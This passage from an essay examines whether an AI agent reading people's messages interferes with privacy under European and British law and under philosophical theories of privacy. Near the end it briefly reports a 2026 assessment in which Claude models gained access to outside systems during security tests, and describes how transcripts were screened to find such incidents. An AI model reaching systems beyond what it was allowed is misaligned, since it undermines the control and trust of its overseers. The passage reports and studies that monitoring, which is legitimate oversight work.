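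The court held that a scan that found no match did not interfere with the right to "informational self-determination", a person's right to decide how others use data about them. This held only if the comparison happened immediately, and if law and technology ensured that the data stayed anonymous and was deleted without a trace. The authorities then had nothing they could connect to a driver or use as the basis for further action. A match did interfere with the right, because the system kept the plate. The court still ruled for the vehicle owners who had complained, and declared the laws void because they were too vague about when and why the police could scan.

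In 2014 the Federal Administrative Court relied on the 2008 ruling to reject a similar complaint from a Bavarian motorist. It found no interference even when the software misread a plate and an officer looked at the image of the false match, provided that the officer did so only to correct the error and deleted the record straight away.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court changed its position in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018). It held that the system interferes with the rights of everyone whose plate it records, including those who produce no match and whose data it deletes immediately. The court reasoned that the police collected the data intentionally, since they set out to check these particular vehicles, and that the check could work only if each plate could lead to a person. It found that automation greatly expanded what the police could do and did not make the measure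 harmless. The authorities had applied a "specific search interest" to all the drivers, so the court found an interference even though most suffered no inconvenience. The court also thought that people in a free society should be able to travel without the state registering them at will or making them account for their honesty.

Speed cameras, by contrast, measure everyone's driving but identify a vehicle only after a violation, so the court treated them differently. It also kept an exception for data that a system picks up unintentionally, for purely technical reasons, and discards without a trace, provided the authorities have no interest in it.

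In 2008 the court considered what the police had left after the scan, much as Kerr's exposure test depends on what a person could observe. In 2018 it considered what the police were trying to do when they started, which is closer to Gorsuch's definition of a search. The later ruling has the advantage that a driver's rights don't depend on whether the computer finds something. Its disadvantage is that millions of uneventful scans become interferences, so the term is less useful for identifying the serious ones. The court could accept this because an interference can still be justified at the second step. It found parts of the Bavarian law unconstitutional, partly because the law did not limit checks to protecting sufficiently important interests, but it allowed the police to keep scanning where they had an adequate reason.

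In February 2023 the court applied similar reasoning to data the police already held. Laws in Hesse and Hamburg let the police run automated analysis across their databases, and Hesse used software from the American company Palantir. The court ruled that such analysis interferes with people's rights separately from the original collection, because it can produce new knowledge about them. The seriousness of the interference depends on the kinds of data and the method, and the court said self-learning systems could pose particular difficulties. The ruling addresses a gap in Kerr's approach, which offers little protection against an agent that reads messages the police have already obtained lawfully.

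### Automated analysis and "processing" in EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which is separate from the human rights court, considered automated analysis in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). A French law let the intelligence services require telephone and internet companies to analyse their customers' traffic and location data for patterns that might reveal a terrorist threat. The analysis covered who communicated with whom, when and where, but not what they said, and the services needed further authorisation to identify anyone it flagged.

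The Court held that the analysis was itself an interference, separate from any later collection of data about the people it flagged. The interference was particularly serious because it covered all users of these services, including people without even a remote connection to terrorism. But a state may order such analysis when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The analysis must last no longer than strictly necessary and be subject to review by a court or independent body. Its criteria must be specific and reliable, and a person must re-examine any positive result before the authorities act against someone.

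The Luxembourg court's approach is stricter than that of the human rights court in Strasbourg, which treated early automated filtering as a fairly light interference in *Big Brother Watch*. This is partly because the Strasbourg court described how interference with an individual's rights deepens as a message moves through the system, whereas the Luxembourg court gave considerable weight to the number of people under analysis.

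EU law may also set a limit that no justification can overcome. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice said that legislation giving public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a state cannot justify compromising the essence of a right by weighing it against other interests. A government that had an agent read everyone's email might argue that only the agent had access. That argument is difficult to make after *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the Court counted a machine's analysis of mere traffic data as a serious interference.

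For most organisations, data protection law matters more than the case law on surveillance. Article 4(2) of the GDPR defines "processing" broadly enough to include erasure. An agent that fetches a message, summarises it and clears the text from its context window has therefore performed several processing operations, and the regulation applies to its operator even if no employee saw the message.

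The agent's reading can be lawful under this definition, but the operator needs a legal basis, must tell people what it is doing unless an exemption applies, and may use only the data necessary for its purpose. A company looking for fraud would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which can include preventing fraud, according to the regulation's preamble. It would then have to weigh those interests against the rights of the people who wrote the messages, and the absence of a human reader could count in its favour. A separate EU directive on police data uses the same definition. The regulation does not cover national security work done only by governments, but EU law applied in *La Quadrature du Net* because private companies had to carry out the analysis.

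Only operations on *personal* data count. In September 2025, the Court of Justice clarified this limit in *EDPS v SRB*, which concerned comments that an EU banking authority had sent to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that such data might not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people who wrote the comments, even though it remains personal for the body that holds the key to the codes. A company might therefore remove names before sending messages to an outside model. This would work poorly for ordinary email, which is full of clues about who wrote it, and a model that can combine those clues makes identification easier.

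### "Examination" in the Investigatory Powers Act

Examination, one of the main terms in British surveillance law, requires a person. Under section 263(7) of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, material is examined only when the "persons" who receive it read it, look at it or listen to it. *Big Brother Watch* quotes the same three verbs from section 16 of the 2000 law under which GCHQ had tapped the cables. In 2000 a computer could match an email address but could do little that anyone would have called reading. Parliament amended the 2016 Act in 2024 but did not change the definition.

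Several safeguards depend on this definition. Under section 152, an agency may select intercepted content for examination only if the selection is necessary and proportionate in all the circumstances. It also generally needs a further warrant to select content by reference to someone known to be in the British Islands if the aim is to find that person's communications. If reading by an AI agent isn't examination, an agency could argue that it doesn't need the further warrant to choose a London resident's messages for the agent to analyse, because it isn't selecting them "for examination".

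There are two ways to resist this conclusion within the Act. One is to read "persons" broadly. In British statutes the word normally includes organisations, and an organisation might be said to read through its software as it does through its staff. But the phrase "looked at or listened to" fits that reading badly. The other is to focus on the selection of data, as Janjeva and colleagues do. They take the duty in section 152 to arise whenever an agency selects stored data for examination, "whether by human review or automated techniques". That would cover an AI agent working alone, but they don't explain how it fits with section 263(7).

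Human rights law is a more reliable safeguard. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires British courts to interpret statutes compatibly with the Convention as far as possible, and makes it unlawful for most public authorities to breach Convention rights. An agency whose AI agent reads a person's mail must therefore be able to justify this under Article 8, even if nobody has "examined" anything. But the person may lose the protection of a specific warrant and its record, which are easier to check than compliance with a general duty of proportionality.

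The Act's definition of interception is less of a problem because it doesn't require anyone to look at the communication. Someone must make the content "available" to a person other than the sender or recipient, but recording it so that a person could consult it later is enough.

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that the Act leaves serious gaps in the regulation of AI. It says British agencies are likely to use AI for tasks such as summarising, translating and profiling, but it infers this from limited public information and from practice in other countries. It recommends prohibiting some uses, especially in automated decision-making.

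### The CETaS study and later guidance

Janjeva and colleagues studied how British agencies should assess the proportionality of automated analysis of data they have already collected. They wrote the study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. Between September 2022 and January 2023 they held interviews and focus groups with 14 people from government, law enforcement and private legal practice, and asked them to judge three invented scenarios. They also reviewed the law and academic literature.

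The participants disagreed about whether a machine intrudes less than a person. One government lawyer thought it important that automated selection invades privacy "without (in the initial stages) being apparent to human consciousness". A law enforcement lawyer said that a computer shouldn't do anything a human would not be allowed to do, but that it might "perhaps" do permitted tasks less intrusively. The study also sets out the opposing view, that intrusion comes from collecting, storing and processing data, whether a person or a machine does it, and does not settle the question. Because it had few participants, most of them practitioners, the study is better evidence of the arguments insiders make than of how common each opinion is.

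Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The system compared the faces of passers-by with a watch list and automatically deleted those that didn't match. In 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that scanning an unmatched face was an interference, but agreed with the police that the effect on Bridges was "negligible". He argued that the court should also count the effect on everyone else in the crowd. The judges replied that a slight impact doesn't become weightier because other people experience it too. Bridges won the appeal on other grounds, including the lack of clear rules on whom the police could put on the list and where they could use the cameras.

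Critics of this reasoning say that a system can have a trivial effect on each person and still place a whole population under surveillance. The German court addressed a similar concern in 2018 when it considered what constant checks would do to a free society. Participants in the CETaS study seldom raised scale, but the study recommends that agencies monitor the cumulative intrusion from systems that feed into one another.

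Its main product is a list of questions for practitioners to use alongside the legal test. They fall under six headings: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. Some concern what happens before human inspection, such as whether an automated filter informs another decision or system. According to the study, a less certain algorithm also usually sends more results to people for checking. A poor fraud-detection agent would therefore cause more intrusion by humans than a good one, because investigators would have to read more innocent messages.

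Official guidance has built on this work. In March 2025, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the use of surveillance powers, said it planned to use inspections to learn how AI might increase the number of people authorities can investigate and change the intrusion on their privacy (IPCO, 2025). The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, followed in April. It adapts the CETaS questions to the stages of an AI model's life, from concept to the use of its results. Calder chaired the panel when she co-wrote the CETaS study, so the aid develops the same approach and is not independent support for it. IPCO says the aid does not replace the legal test.

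The aid includes a question on whether human inspection is "minimal and feasible", which treats inspection by a person as an intrusion on privacy. It also includes questions on whether inspection should be increased, and whether human judgement is involved when a result triggers further data collection or another AI tool. These treat human involvement as a safeguard. The same inspection can be both an intrusion and a safeguard, and the aid leaves practitioners to decide which matters more in a particular case.

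A later CETaS study, *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025), combined a citizens' panel with a survey of more than 3,000 adults. Computer Weekly reports that more people supported than opposed a national security agency processing data, even identifiable medical records. It also quotes the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Brian Leveson, as warning that AI could let investigations cover "far more individuals than was ever previously possible". Public support for processing in general doesn't address Leveson's concern about its scale.

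### Grading the fraud search

If a British police force or intelligence agency runs the fraud search, obtaining and storing the 100,000 messages interferes with the rights of the people who wrote them, even if the agent never reads a message. The agent's reading adds to the interference. The remaining questions are how much it adds and whether the fraud is serious enough to justify the interference.

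The interference is probably slight for the 99,600 messages without notes. A court following *Bridges* might call the effect on each writer negligible. The agency could not use the German ruling of 2008 to claim that there was no interference, because that ruling required deletion without a trace, and the agent's transcripts may preserve every message. The exception that remained in 2018 wouldn't help either, since the agent checked each message for fraud rather than picking it up by accident. Under *La Quadrature du Net*, messages from one company under investigation would probably be much easier to justify than messages from 100,000 people chosen because their data was available.

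The 385 messages recorded only in the notes involve a more serious interference, because the agency now stores an assessment of what someone wrote. Under *Big Brother Watch*, it makes no difference that nobody has read it. The seriousness depends on the content of the note. "Mentions an invoice" reveals little, while "appears to be hiding a debt from her husband" would be a serious intrusion and probably unnecessary for the purpose.

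When the investigator reads the 12 messages, this counts as examination under the 2016 Act and belongs to the Court's third stage. The interference is substantial, but it is also the easiest to supervise because the agency can record who read each message and why.

The 3 messages behind the watch list went straight to the final stage. Nobody examined them under the Act's definition, yet the agency has used them against three people, so they rank near the top of the scale under the graded approach. The agency would then have to answer the third question in *Bank Mellat*, whether a less intrusive measure was available. One possibility is for an officer to read the 3 messages before the agency lists anyone. That would add a human intrusion into three people's mail, but it might prevent a mistaken listing, and most people in that position would presumably prefer it.

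If a private company ran the search, Article 8 would apply less directly, because the Convention binds states. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), where an employer had read an engineer's private messages, the human rights court held that states must still protect employees from excessive monitoring. It told national courts to consider whether the employer had given notice, how far the monitoring went, and whether the employer could have achieved its aim without directly accessing the content of the messages. A company could argue that using an agent is less intrusive because managers see only 12 messages, but the employees could reply that the agent accessed the content of all 100,000.

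## Privacy loss without a human reader

European courts count a machine's reading as an interference with privacy, while Orin Kerr's exposure test is met only once a person could see something. Part of this disagreement is about what privacy is. If people lose privacy only when someone learns something about them, an agent that reads their mail and tells nobody may not have reduced their privacy at all.

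### The case that machines can't invade privacy

In December 2005, the press revealed that the NSA had been intercepting some Americans' international communications without warrants. Within days, the federal appeals judge Richard Posner argued in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (The Washington Post, 2005) that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because "a computer is not a sentient being". Computers searched for names, addresses and telephone numbers that might have intelligence value, so most private messages never reached an intelligence officer.

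In a later passage that Young (2006) quotes, Posner wrote that the law should apply when an officer wants to examine a conversation the program has picked out. The officer would then have to comply with FISA. In 2008 Posner made this a general rule: "Only the human search should raise constitutional or other legal issues."

The argument has two premises:

1. A person loses privacy only when someone comes to know something about them.
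2. A computer does not know anything.

It follows that a scan takes away nobody's privacy unless a person sees the result.

Posner also claimed that sifting by computer protects privacy, because it keeps officers from reading most messages. Whether it does depends on how many messages people would have read without the computer. If an organisation's staff would have read 2,000 messages to find a fraud, an agent that shows an investigator only 12 prevents nearly 2,000 human intrusions. But if nobody would have read any of the messages, because the work would have taken too long, the agent has caused 12 intrusions that would not otherwise have happened.

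Some of Posner's first critics did not dispute his point about computers. In *Posner forgets himself*, Healy (2005) replied the same day and accepted that computers aren't sentient. He objected to Posner's description of surveillance outside FISA as filling "gaps" in the country's defences, because he considered that surveillance secret and illegal.

Matthew Tokson made a fuller legal version of the argument in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011), but he wanted to restrain the government. Internet users give businesses almost everything, including their emails and search terms, so the third-party doctrine could leave them with little constitutional protection. Tokson answered that the businesses' automated equipment processes this information and usually no employee sees it. He concluded that people whose information reaches only automated systems "incur no cognizable loss of privacy",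 so the police should still need a warrant to obtain the data.

Posner and Tokson thus used the same premises for nearly opposite purposes. Posner did not want to restrict the government's computers, whereas Tokson wanted to keep the government away from data held on other people's computers. Tokson's position is awkward if the police run an agent themselves. If users lose no privacy when a provider's software reads their mail, it is hard to see why they would lose any when the government's software reads it. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court later gave users much of the protection that Tokson wanted, without having to decide whether a machine can invade privacy.

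In *Can a Computer Intercept Your Email?*, Boyden (2012) applied the argument to wiretap law. He read the statute to mean that a message is intercepted only if a human could become aware of its contents. He accepted that automated processing can cause harm but thought other areas of law were better suited to address it. Judge Koh's Gmail ruling a year later is hard to reconcile with that reading.

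### Access and control

Long before anyone applied the question to software, philosophers debated whether people lose privacy only when someone learns something about them. According to *access* accounts, people lose privacy when someone actually obtains information about them. According to *control* accounts, they lose it when they can no longer decide who obtains the information. The two accounts differ most clearly over information that someone has collected but not yet looked at, which includes much of what Snowden revealed the NSA and GCHQ were gathering.

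Kevin Macnish (2018) defends an access account in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*. He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and finding it half an hour later on a stranger's table. She tells him truthfully that she kept it shut and made sure nobody else read it. In his view, he lost control of the diary during that time but did not lose any privacy.

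Macnish then varies the story to separate privacy from other interests. In one version, the stranger reads the diary out of curiosity and does nothing further, so the owner loses privacy but suffers no other harm. In another, she hasn't opened it, but she guesses from the owner's expression that it contains something embarrassing and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. The owner has lost no privacy but is probably worse off than in the first version. Macnish concludes that collecting people's data can be seriously wrong, and sometimes worse than reading it, without violating their privacy.

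This only partly supports Posner. Macnish accepts that the NSA did not violate the privacy of people whose messages it stored and never opened, but he thinks it may have harmed them in other ways.

The philosopher Julie Inness, a leading proponent of control accounts of privacy, argued that access accounts misclassify many violations as mere threats. In one of her examples, a woman hides under her bed to avoid a man looking in through the window. He never sees her, but Inness thinks he has violated her privacy by forcing her to hide in her own bedroom. Macnish replies that the man has intruded on a private space by looking into it, so an access account can explain that part of the wrong. Macnish considers making her hide a further wrong, but not a violation of her privacy.

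Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, defend a control account and argue that Macnish's diary case is a poor test because the owner left the diary behind. In their own example, a storm blows a diary out of an unzipped bag, and a helpful pedestrian can't avoid reading some of it as he picks it up. He gains access but violates nobody's right to privacy. They infer that Macnish's stranger is innocent because she did not cause the loss of control, not because she kept the diary shut.

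In Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's own test case, Smith secretly taps his neighbour Jones's telephone with a device that doesn't interfere with Jones's property. Jones is away for several months and makes no calls, so Smith hears nothing. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt think Smith has clearly violated Jones's right to privacy, which an access account can't explain.

An access theorist could answer that Smith only attempted a violation, and that an attempt can be a serious wrong. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt partly invite this answer by saying that Smith would still have violated Jones's right if the tap had malfunctioned without his knowledge. But in that case Jones arguably wouldn't have lost control of anything either, so the intuition that Smith did wrong may come from what he was trying to do.

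Control accounts also risk counting too much as a privacy violation. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a man who invents an X-ray device that can see through walls. His neighbours can no longer stop him from looking at them, but it seems wrong to say that he has violated their privacy before he points the device at anyone's house. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt respond by distinguishing two kinds of control. People lose "republican" control as soon as someone else is *able* to get at their information, but they lose "negative" control only if someone tries to get at it and they can't prevent this. In Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's view, a violation requires a loss of negative control that results from another agent's responsible action.

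They conclude that the NSA violates people's right to privacy when it stores their information, "even if no employee of the NSA (or others) ever looks" at it. Their distinction makes this conclusion harder to reach, because an agency that stores messages and doesn't try to open them looks rather like the inventor who hasn't pointed his device at anyone. They would presumably say that collecting the messages was an attempt to gain access. Munch (2021), in *Why ‘Negative Control’ is a Dead End*, rejects the whole approach and argues that negative control is unrelated to violations of the right to privacy.

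Unlike some other control theorists, Leonhard Menges thinks that unread collection doesn't reduce privacy. In *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?* (2020), he argues that privacy depends on whether a person is the right kind of source of any flow of information about them. On this account, information that nobody accesses hasn't flowed anywhere, so the person's privacy is undiminished. Menges therefore agrees with Macnish about messages that an agency stores and never opens, though they disagree about what privacy is.

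These views differ more clearly about a stolen diary than about a forgotten one. Suppose a thief breaks into a desk, photographs every page of a diary without reading it and puts the diary back. The thief plans to read the photographs that evening but drops the memory card in a river, and the owner never finds out. On Macnish's account, the owner has lost no privacy, although the thief tried to take some and put the owner at risk for an afternoon. On Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's account, the thief violated the owner's right to privacy at the desk. Macnish can explain most of what was wrong with the thief's conduct, so the example doesn't refute him. But it makes his description seem strained, since the attempt was wrong precisely because it targeted the owner's privacy.

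Now suppose the thief uploads the photographs to a language model before losing the card. The model reads every page, nobody asks it a question, and the service deletes the text an hour later. The answer is the same as before under the control account, but under the access account it depends on whether a model can be the "someone" who gains access. Macnish was writing about intelligence agencies whose human analysts searched stored data, so he had little need to settle that question.

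### Whether a language model knows what it reads

Posner's premise that a computer knows nothing can mean that it isn't conscious, that it doesn't understand what it processes, or that it can't do anything with the content. In 2005 one could treat these as the same claim, since all three seemed true of a program that searched for telephone numbers. For a language model, some of these claims can be true while others are false.

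Posner's word "sentient" suggests consciousness. No one has shown that current language models are conscious, so on this reading the premise may well be true. But anyone who relies on it still has to explain why the reader's consciousness matters to the person whose mail is read. One answer is that being seen can be shameful or humiliating, and only a conscious observer can look down on anyone. This explains why many people would rather undress in front of a machine than a stranger.

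The view that only a conscious reader can invade privacy does little to explain why people keep a bank statement or a message to a union organiser private. They mostly do so because of what someone might do with the information. If a police officer who had read a suspect's letters turned out to have no inner experience, few suspects would conclude that they had kept their privacy. The view also implies, oddly, that if a future model became conscious and did exactly the same work, it would begin to invade people's privacy even though nothing else in their lives had changed.

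The case for the second reading, understanding, draws on a branch of philosophy that treats privacy as other people's ignorance. The law professor Ian Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger’s Robot*, uses this approach to argue that machines can reduce privacy without being conscious. (He and Orin Kerr are different people.) His argument runs as follows:

1. Privacy is a relation between a person, a fact about them and someone or something that might learn it. In its simplest form, a person has privacy about a fact in relation to a reader if the reader doesn't know it.
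2. Privacy comes in degrees. A person has less of it as a reader learns more facts, or as more readers learn the same fact.
3. A reader can reduce it without having knowledge in the full sense. A true belief that the reader has formed by a reliable method is enough.
4. A machine can form such beliefs.
5. So a machine can reduce someone's privacy even if no person ever learns what it has found.

Ian Kerr illustrates the fourth step with a shopping trolley containing cocoa-butter lotion, a large bag, zinc and magnesium supplements and a blue rug. A person could infer from these items that the shopper is pregnant. Kerr adapts the example from an algorithm that the American retailer Target used to find pregnant customers. He sees no reason to deny that the inference, if reliable when a person makes it, is also reliable when software makes it.

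The difficulty is that thermometers are reliable too, and nobody thinks a thermometer knows how warm a room is. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars therefore required that a knower also recognise its own reports as reliable. This excludes thermometers, but it may also exclude small children and puppies, who seem to know many things. Robert Brandom proposed a weaker condition, that the knower must understand what would support the belief and what the belief would support.

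Ian Kerr thought that some robots already met this condition. One of his examples was Xavier, a robot that Carnegie Mellon University had built some twenty years earlier, which kept revising its estimate of where it was in a building. The example is fairly weak, because this estimate, which roboticists call a "belief", is a set of probabilities about positions, and Xavier could do little with it except steer.

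A language model is a better example because, given an email about "tidying up the March invoices", it can describe what the writer may have meant, which other messages would confirm this and what would follow if it were true. Doubting that this is real understanding, on the grounds that the model could produce suitable text without grasping anything, is hard to distinguish from doubting that the model is conscious. If a reader shows understanding by answering questions and drawing correct conclusions, models have a good deal of it, and Posner's premise is probably false.

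The understanding account has the strange result that a machine's false belief that someone is a fraudster doesn't reduce that person's privacy about fraud, because a false belief is not knowledge. If the three people on the watch list are innocent, they have lost privacy only over what their messages actually said. The mistake is a separate harm, and it may be far worse for them than the loss of privacy.

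On the third reading, the test is whether the machine can act on content. Ian Kerr distinguishes a machine that *diminishes* privacy by forming beliefs from one that may also *violate* it by acting on them, for example by changing how an official treats someone. An AI agent with tools can act on what it reads, so Posner's premise is false on this reading. But the test risks covering too much, since a spam filter acts on the content of every email and a thermostat acts on the temperature of someone's bedroom. Ian Kerr avoids this by requiring belief as well as action. He thinks a talking doll or a home assistant such as Amazon's Alexa did not itself diminish privacy, as long as it passed nothing to a more sophisticated system.

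Boyden's reply is strongest against this third reading. If an automated system puts an innocent person on a watch list, the complaint seems to be about unfair treatment, and the person could make the same complaint if the system had used public records. But the reply is weaker when the system is right. Suppose an insurer's agent reads a customer's private emails, correctly infers that she has depression and raises her premium by exactly the amount the insurer's published rules require. Her objection is that the insurer had no business using her emails, and that objection is hard to state without mentioning privacy.

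| What "knowing" requires | Is it true that a language model knows nothing? | What Posner's argument still has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Quite possibly | Why it matters to the writer of a message whether the reader is conscious |
| Understanding | Probably not, if understanding shows in what a reader can do | Why only human understanding reduces privacy |
| Capacity to act on the content | No, if the model has tools | Why acting on private information isn't a privacy harm |

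Whether most of the writers in the fraud search lost any privacy depends on whether a model can know things. If only people can, most of the writers lost none, which is also the result under Orin Kerr's exposure test. If a model can too, the writers of all 100,000 messages lost some privacy in relation to the agent. For most of them the loss is brief, but the notes on 400 messages preserve what the agent concluded.

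Mainz and Uhrenfeldt discuss an example from the philosopher Adam Moore that resembles the 99,600 messages without notes. Someone with no short-term memory uses an X-ray device to look inside another person's safe and immediately forgets what was there. Moore thinks this still violates the owner's right to privacy, because the viewer has crossed a boundary without justification. On Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's account, the organisation has likewise violated the rights of everyone whose message it set out to read without their agreement, including people whose messages the agent forgot within minutes.

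### Power and chilled behaviour

One can also object to Posner because of what a machine's owner can do, even if the machine knows nothing. In *When Robot Eyes Are Watching You* (2014), Bankston and Stepanovich conclude from American case law that a robot reading someone's email is at least as bad for privacy as a person reading it, and possibly worse. They note that robots work at much greater scale and speed and have perfect memories.

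The argument about memory doesn't quite fit today's agents, which lose access to text once it leaves the context window, though the operator's transcript can preserve that text. The argument about scale is stronger, because an agent removes the labour that used to force an organisation to choose whom to investigate.

An article on the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker argues that such worries are about people. Stored data can be misused, and an algorithm may flag records for analysts to read, but the article says both objections concern what humans do afterwards. On this view, algorithms could safely go through anyone's data if they could be separated from every problem that humans might cause. The article's example of an action triggered by an algorithm is human access to a record, which leaves out cases like the watch list, where the agent acts by itself.

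Macnish explains why it can be reasonable to feel threatened by someone who holds private information, even if they haven't looked at it. He uses the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's way of analysing risk, which asks who makes a decision, who benefits from it and who suffers any harm. While the owner has the diary, the owner fills all three roles. Once the stranger has it, she decides whether to sell its secrets and would keep the money, while the owner's reputation would suffer. In the fraud search, the organisation decides how long to keep the transcripts and benefits if they prove useful later, while the people who wrote the messages bear the risk of misuse.

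The FBI's past surveillance is a reason to take that risk seriously. Tokson's article describes how the FBI recorded as many as half a million conversations between 1941 and the mid-1960s. It used what it gathered to catch spies and mafia members, but also to intimidate congressmen who were investigating it and to try to drive Martin Luther King Jr. to suicide. Although humans listened to those conversations, an archive that only a machine has read is just as available to an official who later wants to use it that way, and it is easier to search.

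People who fear being watched may change their behaviour without knowing whether anyone is watching. The classic example is Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison, the panopticon, in which inmates can't see whether a guard is looking at them and so behave as if one always is. Macnish thinks state surveillance can similarly deter people from joining protests or criticising policies, which lawyers call a chilling effect. He regards this as a grave harm but not a loss of privacy, because it can happen whether or not anyone has looked.

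In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), the law professor Ryan Calo divides privacy harm into two kinds. *Subjective* harm is the anxiety or embarrassment that comes from believing you are under unwanted observation. *Objective* harm happens when someone's information is used against them in a way they did not expect or were forced to accept. Neither kind requires a human reader, because people can suffer subjective harm even if no one is observing them, and a machine can cause objective harm by itself.

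On Calo's account, the three people on the watch list have suffered an objective privacy harm, even though nobody has read their messages. The people who wrote the 99,600 messages suffer a subjective harm only if they learn of the search or suspect it. So an organisation could avoid causing subjective harm by keeping its agent secret. Calo can accept this because he separates harm from violation, so a secret watcher may violate someone's privacy without harming them yet. But then chilling effects are a poor basis for deciding whether a secret search needs a warrant, because they weaken as the search becomes better hidden.

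People also put up with a lot of recording because they expect it to make no difference to them. *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (Stanley, 2019), a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes a shop in the 1980s with a camera wired to a video recorder. Customers knew it was recording them but generally expected not to be affected. That expectation was sensible when someone had to watch the tape, but it is much less so if software analyses all the footage as it arrives.

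Macnish would prefer campaigners to stop calling mass collection a privacy violation. Agencies can easily reply that their analysts open very few messages, which doesn't address insecurity or the risk of abuse. This may be good advice for a public debate, but in court, a claimant under Article 8 who conceded that privacy was not involved would give up the argument that storage alone is an interference.

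### How people react to automated watchers

If Posner were right about what people value in privacy, they would mind being observed by a machine less than by a person. Tokson thought the evidence supported this. He concluded from his survey of internet users and other data that users "sharply distinguish" between disclosing information to people and to automated systems.

Raveendhran and Fast (2021) reached a similar result in *Humans Judge, Algorithms Nudge*, a series of experiments on tracking employees' behaviour. Participants were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than tracking that involved people. They worried less about being judged negatively, which made them feel more autonomous.

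Schlund and Zitek (2024) found almost the opposite in four experiments with 107, 157, 117 and 814 participants. In the first, participants recalled times when a person or an algorithm had monitored them. In the second and third, they came up with ideas while either a human or what they believed was an AI system monitored their work. In the fourth, they imagined working in a call centre. People under algorithmic monitoring felt less autonomous in three of the four experiments. They also performed worse in both idea-generation tasks, and in the first and fourth experiments they reported stronger intentions to resist.

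These results conflict less than they appear to. Raveendhran and Fast's participants preferred technology because it seemed not to judge them. The algorithms in Schlund and Zitek's experiments did judge people, and participants may have doubted that software could consider their circumstances. In the call-centre experiment, participants felt less loss of autonomy and resisted less when told that the monitoring was meant to help them develop, not to evaluate them. People may therefore care more about how the observations are used than about whether the watcher is human.

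The design of a machine can also change how people respond to it. Calo (2015) discusses Ms. Dewey, a Microsoft search site with a human-looking host. He cites research showing people respond to such figures much as they would to a real person, even though they know nobody is there. In *Engineering Human Cooperation*, people played a game in which they could contribute money to a fund that benefited the whole group. Half of them saw pictures of Kismet, a robot with human-like eyes, on their screens, and they contributed 29% more than the other half.

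The study compared a robot's image with no image, so it can't show whether a person would have had a stronger effect. Its result also calls for caution because two later meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues (2017) found no evidence that images of eyes and similar cues make people more generous overall.

If the Kismet result is sound, a picture of a robot changed people's behaviour even though it couldn't collect any information about them, so people's reactions can differ greatly from their real loss of privacy. An agent that reads 100,000 messages in the background may learn a great deal without affecting anyone's behaviour, because nobody notices it. Ian Kerr points out that designers can exploit this by making a capable robot look simple, so that people don't realise what it can learn about them.

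None of the experiments tested an agent that reads an archive without giving feedback. Most participants knew they were being watched or were asked to imagine it, and their answers concern comfort, performance and willingness to accept monitoring. These answers can't settle whether people have a right not to be read by machines. An employee who no longer minds monitoring may still have a right to refuse it, and someone who is merely irritated by a spam filter has probably not been wronged.

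The findings could matter more under the *Katz* test, which depends on expectations of privacy. Tokson used his evidence about internet users this way. But such a test can protect people less as they get used to being watched. If employers and governments made machine reading routine, later surveys might show that hardly anyone expected to avoid it, and the government could then cite those surveys to argue that it needed no warrant.

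## How an AI agent differs from a filter

Much of the law on automated reading developed around software simpler than an AI agent. Posner had in mind programs that searched for names and telephone numbers, the hash-matching cases concern software that compares files with a list, and the Gmail litigation concerned a scanner that chose advertisements. The surveillance court's view that data stays inert until someone retrieves and uses it fits these tools well but fits an AI agent less well, and how much less depends partly on how the operator configures the agent.

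| | Keyword filter or file matcher | Spam or advertising scanner | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it interprets | Whether a listed word, number or file is present | Features of the text that suggest a category | What the message means, including slang and hints |
| What it infers | Nothing beyond the match | The category its designers chose | Possibly traits, motives and identities that nobody asked about |
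| What it retains | Usually only the matches | A score, and sometimes a profile of the user | Notes and transcripts, if the operator keeps them |
| What it can do | Flag, block or forward | Move a message or pick an advertisement | Whatever its tools allow |
| What outsiders can get from it | Very little | Very little | Whatever they can persuade it to pass on |

### Interpreting content

In 2026 Anthropic used a filter and a language model in the same investigation. Its Claude models had gained access to outside systems during security tests, and the company wanted to know whether this had happened at other times. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how software first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. The search found the four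 incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

The first scan could detect a web address but couldn't distinguish an attack on a website from a passing mention of one. Claude had to judge that from the rest of the transcript, as a human reviewer would have. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to read them all, so without Claude nobody would have read most of them.

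Filters cover records more completely than agents do, because a filter applies the same test to every record, whereas an agent may choose where to look. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts relied on an agentic search and missed a group that also had internet access. An organisation that says its agent reviewed every message should therefore check this against the record of the agent's tool calls.

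### Inference and re-identification

People reveal things in their messages that they never state. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of security and privacy, describes earlier work by Staab and colleagues showing that language models could infer people's age, location and occupation from indirect clues in their writing. More recent experiments try to find people's names.

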